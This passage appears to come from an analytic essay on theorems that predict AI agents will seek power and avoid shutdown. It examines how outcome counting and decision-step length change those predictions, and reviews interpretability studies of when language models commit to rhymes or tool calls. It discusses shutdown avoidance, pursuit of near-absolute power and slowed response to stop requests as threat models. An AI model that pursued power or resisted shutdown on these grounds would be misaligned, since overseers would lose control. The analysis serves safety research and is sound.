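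Gallow prefers outcomes that record the agent's choices, since a real agent might care about what it does as well as what it gets. This is reasonable, but it makes the results depend on how many separate choices the model contains. One result guarantees that an agent choosing among n acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one. With three acts, that minimum is 25%. With the 128 closed-loop plans in the earlier example, it is 1/2¹²⁷, which is too small to be useful in practice.

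Gallow also finds that if desires follow a normal distribution, an agent is more likely to choose an act the less that act leaves to chance. Gallow measures an act's predictability by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares, and taking the square root. An act with only one possible outcome scores 1. Suppose the coding agent's plan includes ten tool calls, each with two equally likely replies that make no difference to the finished work. The plan scores 1 if outcomes include only the finished work, but about 0.03 if they also include the replies. In the second case, a plan to shut down immediately looks far more predictable.

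A whole plan includes the effort and risk of reaching a position, which a ranking of positions leaves out. POWER measures how useful a position is once the agent occupies it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become one because it would take a long time and they would be likely to fail. Thorstad similarly distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what the agent will pursue.

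### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli state their main results without time steps. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in set A or set B. The rule is *retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.

If there are n such permutations, and applying them to the parameters favouring A never gives the same parameter twice, then among the permuted versions of any parameter, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. Leaving out ties, the share favouring B is at least n/(n + 1).

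The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the reward depends on what the player holds at step 1,000, with a positive weight for each kind of item. A player who stays in the first room can get only a key. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives n = 3, so among the permuted weightings that favour either staying or leaving, at least three quarters favour leaving.

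An agent can tend to stay alive without being good at getting what it values. In a simplified Pac-Man example, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In four of the six orders, the best outcome is eating a fruit, which requires staying alive. The worst outcome is also eating a fruit in four orders, so an agent minimising utility would stay alive equally often.

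The theorem needs no time step, but anyone who applies it must choose what to permute. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible moves. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that every move except climbing down a ladder leads to death. If the agent can be retargeted among first moves, at least four times as many parameters lead it to choose one of the other moves as lead it to choose the ladder, so it will tend to die. If it can be retargeted among the screens it could reach by step 1,000, it will tend to take the ladder and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

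The theorem also doesn't specify how to count the outcomes. If we count kinds of item, n is 3, but if we count complete screens, n is much larger, because leaving the room allows many more combinations of scores, items and surroundings. Both counts are valid, but they describe different sets of possible goals.

Step length may affect retargetability itself in one respect, not just how we describe it. For a trained agent, retargetability is a property of the training process. Turner and Tadepalli argue that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, can't be retargeted away from the first room because it never finds the key. Go-Explore, which was designed for difficult exploration, probably can. They speculate that more capable methods will generally be more retargetable. In the four rooms, longer actions helped an agent reach distant places sooner. If longer steps let an agent discover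 outcomes during training that it would otherwise miss, they could make the trained agent easier to retarget, including towards outcomes that require power.

### Power in a decision tree

Tarsney uses decision trees in which only the final outcome has value. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney considers four precise definitions of "wider". He then asks what a *random agent* would choose. Such an agent's goals come from a process that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

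| The lotteries in one position | A random agent choosing between the two |
|---|---|
| include all those in the other, and more | is more likely to choose the first |
| extend beyond those in the other in every direction | almost certainly chooses the first |
| include a relabelled copy of those in the other, and more | is at least as likely to choose the first |
| extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | is more likely to choose the first |

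"In every direction" means that the agent could start from any lottery in the smaller set, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still be in the larger set. Money or computing power might have roughly this effect, since both help with many goals. Survival fits the first row if a living agent can do nothing and so produce the same lottery as a dead one. Doing nothing has the same role as idling in the coding fork.

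As before, splitting a choice into steps changes nothing in such a tree if the same lotteries remain available. But Tarsney's strategies are closed-loop plans for the whole tree, and an open-loop planner has fewer lotteries to choose from. On route H, its best chance of getting the prize is 1/2. We still need to know what the agent can observe before it acts.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and correctly predict which position random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

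An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the position that rules out the terrible one, where its value is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the other position, where its value is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Knowing that all outcomes are treated alike doesn't tell us which kind of agent is more common. Similarly, in the corridors of unequal length, the better direction depended on whether one state was bad and the rest good, or the reverse.

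Many real choices are therefore likely to remain unranked, since most actions make some things possible and rule out others. Tarsney expects the theory to be more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Having that much power is better than almost any alternative for almost every goal, so an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. If agents live in a world with many competing powers, as people do, the theory may predict little about them.

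Whether an agent has near-absolute power also depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes, as Tarsney acknowledges. Suppose the coding agent is certain to produce whichever possible finished version of a program it chooses. If those versions are the outcomes, it has absolute power, and dividing its tool calls into tokens doesn't change that. If each outcome also includes the result of a fair coin toss that the agent can't influence, it can't make any outcome more than 50% likely, even though it has the same control over the program.

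## Whether the decision step is a fact about the agent

In the post that answered the unread-blog example, Turner used Pac-Man to argue against the view that whoever writes the model decides how finely to divide outcomes. That does look like the modeler's decision, as does how finely to divide time.

Suppose Pac-Man is next to a red ghost. If he moves left, he dies and stays on a game-over screen forever. Moving right keeps the rest of the game open, and is optimal for most reward functions when γ is close to 1. A sceptic might object that the game-over screen could equally be represented as 5 googolplex different states, which would make dying optimal for most reward functions.

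Turner answers that this is a factual claim about the agent, and that it is false. Whoever trains the agent must choose its inputs, such as the picture on the screen, and what its outputs do, such as moving Pac-Man left. If the next screen depends only on the present screen and the latest move, these choices and the rules of the game determine the whole MDP. The agent sees one screen after this death, so no reward function defined on what it sees could assign different rewards to 5 googolplex versions of that death.

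A commenter whom Turner calls Adam agreed that the inputs and outputs fix the model, but replied that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of inputs and outputs. Somebody could build a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Moving right would then no longer be power-seeking, because each direction leads to one end state. (With independent random rewards, each direction is better for half of reward functions. If moving right led to 99 end states, it would be better for 99%.)

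In Adam's view, modellers trade simplicity against performance. A model with few states and actions is easier to understand and use, but an agent needs more of both to handle subtle situations. The three-state game is therefore too simple for an agent to perform well, while a model that records a blog nobody reads is more complex than it needs to be. Adam doubted that this leaves only one correct model, but he expected the acceptable ones to be similar enough to lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

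Turner answered that the interface between an agent and its environment is an empirical matter, because people either build an agent with three input states or they don't. The prediction isn't subjective just because they could have built a different one. To predict what future agents will do, we combine the facts about the environment with our beliefs about which designs people will use and which goals each design will lead to. Adam also worried that checking the number of states would require running a possibly dangerous agent. Turner replied that it is enough to inspect the agent's inputs, its outputs and the environment.

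This works well for Pac-Man, but a language-model agent has several interfaces at once. The network takes in text and produces probabilities for the next token. The software around it takes in complete outputs and runs the commands they contain. An orchestrator may exchange only instructions and summaries with the same agent. All three interfaces physically exist, so inspecting the system gives three MDPs.

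*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a more general case for Adam's side. It argues that the boundary between nearly any agent and its environment can be drawn in many plausible ways, and that identifying the source of an action depends on an arbitrary commitment. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for a language-model agent, since each of its interfaces is better suited to some questions than to others.

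### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland, the closed network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, is harder for Turner to answer because designers could build it and it doesn't misdescribe anything.

Thorstad uses the Dreamland example to ask whether the threat that Turner and colleagues identify is *durable*, meaning that it has no easy fix. If Dreamland is large enough and the agent can stay in any of its states, the theorems imply that agents will tend to enter it at every discount rate, but they might do nothing harmful there.

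Defenders of the theorems can accept this prediction, but then we could easily fix shutdown avoidance by giving agents a Dreamland and teaching them about it. Alternatively, they can give the reply mentioned earlier, that a sensible agent would value all these similar states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But if an agent would treat a large network much like a single state, we can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

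A defender's best reply is probably to agree that similar states should count as one, and to apply that rule everywhere. Dreamland and shutdown would then each count as one outcome. The rooms would still count as several if the agent can do different things in them and its goals are likely to depend on those differences. Most goals would still favour avoiding shutdown, but the theorem alone would no longer show this. We would also need evidence about which differences matter to real agents, just as Turner and ofer needed it in their dispute over the action log.

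How much evidence depends on the size of Dreamland. Suppose it has 100 states, each room has one state where the agent can settle, and γ is close to 1. If goals assign an independent reward to every state, Dreamland is best for 100 out of 102 of them, or 98%. If goals treat Dreamland as one state, it is best for only a third. For Dreamland to be best overall, more than about 26% of goals, by weight, would have to distinguish between its states. (These figures, like the ones for shutdown below, are worked examples based on the published definitions.)

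### Dividing shutdown into steps

The same problem can arise when a modeller shortens the decision step. A computer passes through many internal states as it shuts down, and a detailed enough model could include them all.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which takes one step, or carry on through three other states before the run ends. Each state has an independent reward between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. Shutdown is better for 1/24 of reward functions, or about 4%. Splitting shutdown into three distinguishable internal steps, each with its own reward, raises that share to 50%, and splitting it into six raises it to 96%, because a longer shutdown collects more rewards. If each of the six steps carries only a sixth of the usual reward, the share drops to about 2%.

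Permanent shutdown doesn't need this correction, because the agent collects rewards forever whatever it chooses. Suppose γ is close to 1 and the alternative to shutdown is settling in either of two finished states.

| How the model represents permanent shutdown | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is better |
|---|---|
| One state | 1/3 |
| A fixed sequence of 1,000 states, the last of which is permanent | 1/3 |
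| A fixed cycle of 1,000 states | about 1/4 |
| 1,000 states, any of which the agent can choose to stay in | more than 99% |

The cycle makes shutdown slightly less attractive. Its average reward is close to 1/2, so the cycle is better only when both finished states are worth less than about 1/2.

Only the bottom row is a Dreamland, and it assumes that the agent can still choose between states after shutdown. Turner's position helps here because we can check that assumption by inspecting the machine. If the processor has stopped, the agent can't choose anything. If "shutdown" means moving the agent to a sealed environment where it keeps running, the bottom row may be accurate. Dividing time more finely therefore doesn't create a Dreamland unless it also adds choices.

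### Four tests for the decision step

We can also look for facts about when an agent decides. There are at least four reasonable things to examine: where new information enters, where the environment can change, which unit is rewarded in training, and where the agent settles on what it will do.

Under the *information test*, a step lasts until the agent learns something new about the world. For most language-model agents, this happens at the end of a turn, when the tool's reply arrives. A model reads each token it has written before choosing the next one, but doing so gives it no new information about the world.

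Under the *environment test*, a step lasts until the world can change. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which this test and the information test differ. An agent commits to moving left three times and then up, without looking between moves. It has miscounted, so its third move pushes a box into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck, and its fourth runs into a wall. The agent receives no new information during the four moves, but the third makes the puzzle impossible to solve.

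Under the *training test*, a step is the unit that receives its own reward or credit. That unit can change as a single model is trained. A language model first learns to predict individual tokens in existing text, and later training may assign credit to tokens, turns or whole runs.

The *commitment test* defines a step as the period from when the agent settles what it will do until it settles something else. The agent could settle this before it writes the first token of a tool call, or halfway through its reasoning. Neither the agent's interface nor the way a critic's predictions vary between turns can show when this happens.

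Suppose the coding agent writes a 500-token tool call that runs a script of 20 commands.

| Test | Decision step in this example | What it helps us predict |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the whole call | whether the agent can respond to events |
| Environment | each of the 20 commands | when the agent gains or loses available outcomes |
| Training | a token, a turn or the whole run, depending on the stage | which goals and habits the agent is likely to learn |
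| Commitment | unknown without looking inside the model | which alternatives the agent really considers, and when someone could change its choice |

The tests disagree because they measure different things. We need the information test to find out whether the agent could notice a stop request while the script is running, and the environment test to find out when it gained access to a server. Turner is right that these are matters of fact, but the facts don't determine one decision step for every purpose, so Adam's question about which model to use remains open.

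### Planning a rhyme

The commitment test is the hardest to apply, and much of the evidence comes from models writing poetry. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. They initially guessed that it wrote word by word with little forethought.

When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.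 They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

In these cases, the language model has provisionally chosen how the line will end before it writes the first word. The tokens in between are mostly choices about how to reach that ending, so a formal model that treats each token as a fresh choice among all possible endings misdescribes how the agent decides.

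Three studies of other models give less uniform results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured the difference in a model's internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. One model, for example, changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

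Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the researchers concluded that even models with 1 billion parameters plan ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if something inside it both causes a later word and causes the model to choose earlier words that fit that word. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Switching off its features for the planned word made it less likely to write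 "an", so it was planning one word ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen had models write couplets and intervened at the end of the first line. In the larger models, this changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words in the altered line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the words in the original line did, so the models carried the rhyme forward without choosing the rest of the line to lead up to it.

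*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model can represent a future word without using that representation to write. Ma and Rui trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activity. In the largest models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, probes could often predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote, so the information at the line break had almost no effect.

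A model can look back at a rhyme while writing without committing to an ending in advance. Treating each token as a choice still looks reasonable for most of the models Ma and Rui tested, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B make at least one choice several tokens early. Ordinary text may contain few choices like this. In general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency.

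All these models are small or old by current standards. Ma and Rui found that signs of planning increase with model size, as did Hanna and Ameisen, so more capable models may plan further ahead.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Choosing a rhyme is very different from the decisions that matter for power-seeking. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case, the decision to call a tool. They tested two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, on two benchmarks where calling a tool is only sometimes the right response.

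A probe could predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Its score was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning, then improved until they were nearly perfect by the end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

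The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A push in an unrelated direction never reversed the decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model originally explained that it couldn't play the song. After the push, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

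These results suggest that a model can lean strongly towards an action before its visible reasoning begins, but they don't show that it has already decided. A probe might only detect that a request matches one of the available tools, which makes a tool call likely in any case. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the push from activity before the reasoning but kept applying it while the model wrote, so the reversals could have happened at any point in the turn.

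*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a task where a model has to judge whether to intervene. Before any reasoning, a probe could identify which of five types of situation the model faced with about 51% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy fell to about 34% by the end of the reasoning. The decision itself became predictable only late in the reasoning.

An agent may commit to an action at different points in different tasks. If it settles on a tool call before it starts to reason, treating the turn as a single decision describes the choice well. If it decides while reasoning, a turn-level model leaves out the point at which the agent decides and the chance to influence that decision by changing the reasoning. In either case, not every token is a separate decision about whether to act.

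### Subgoals inside a network

Networks that output one action at a time can also represent choices that last many steps. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some experts moved around a grid, while others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data didn't include which location an expert was heading for, but in the grid world a probe could recover it from the network's internal activity. The researchers could make a network head for a chosen location by adjusting that activity.

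They then froze the network and trained a second one to control it. They didn't specify where one subgoal ended and the next began, but the controller learned to switch at almost exactly those moments. When they trained both networks together, the controller usually switched only once, at the beginning.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a decision step longer than the base step can be a fact about a network. The researchers didn't choose the switching times, and the controller found them only when the network had already learned to predict the experts. But the tasks had clearly separate subgoals, and it isn't known whether a language model working on a software project has decision steps that are as clearly defined.

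The length of the step also affected what the agents could learn. The harder tasks used longer sequences of locations in new orders, and an agent earned a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. When the trained network chose one action at a time, it succeeded by chance about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to work. When the agent instead chose between the controller's internal settings, each of which could last many steps, it learned to succeed most of the time. A version that had to choose a new setting at every step did well at first but didn't improve.

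The agent that chose single actions could have taken every successful sequence, so ordinary POWER would have counted them all. Turner and colleagues' alternative version, which counts only policies the agent knows about, would have given very different results for the two agents. Kobayashi and colleagues also provide some evidence that longer steps help training find outcomes it would otherwise miss, including ones that require power.

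### An agent that chooses its own step length

In *PACE*, the agent learns to choose the length of the step. Li and colleagues adapted a model with 7 billion parameters so that, each time it observes its surroundings, it plans eight actions and decides whether to carry out one, two, four or all eight before looking again. Each action is a direction or a complete command, so individual tokens are not choices for this agent. This is a clear case of Turner's point that the design of an agent determines what its actions are.

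The agent had a limited number of decisions per run, such as six in Sokoban, and failed if it ran out. The researchers compared it with the same trained model using a fixed number of actions per decision. They picked the best fixed number for each of seven settings afterwards.

| Setting | Best fixed number of actions | Success with that number | Success when the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
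| Sliding puzzle | 3 | 45.3% | 60.9% |
| Sokoban | 8 | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| Simulated household, unfamiliar rooms | 7 or 8 | 38.5% | 48.7% |
| Science tasks, long | 8 | 44.3% | 57.4% |

When the agent chose the number of actions per decision, its success rate rose by 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points across all seven settings, and it used fewer decisions on average. In science tasks of medium length, it chose eight actions in 82.9% of its decisions but succeeded 20 percentage points more often than when it always took eight. This suggests that the occasional shorter steps mattered, though the experiment doesn't show which ones.

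Agents don't necessarily choose well without this training. The researchers asked an existing model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to choose how many actions to take. It did better in Sokoban than with the best fixed number they tried (57.8% against 43.8%), but worse in short science tasks (46.3% against 58.2%).

No fixed step length describes the trained agent's decisions, because the agent also chooses how many actions to take before it next observes its environment. A model of the agent therefore has to be a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) that includes this number in each choice.

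As with long subtasks, committing to eight actions delays any response to a stop request. The limit in these experiments applied to decisions rather than actions, which rewards an agent for observing its environment less often. An agent trained this way could become slower to respond to a stop request even if it gains nothing by resisting one.
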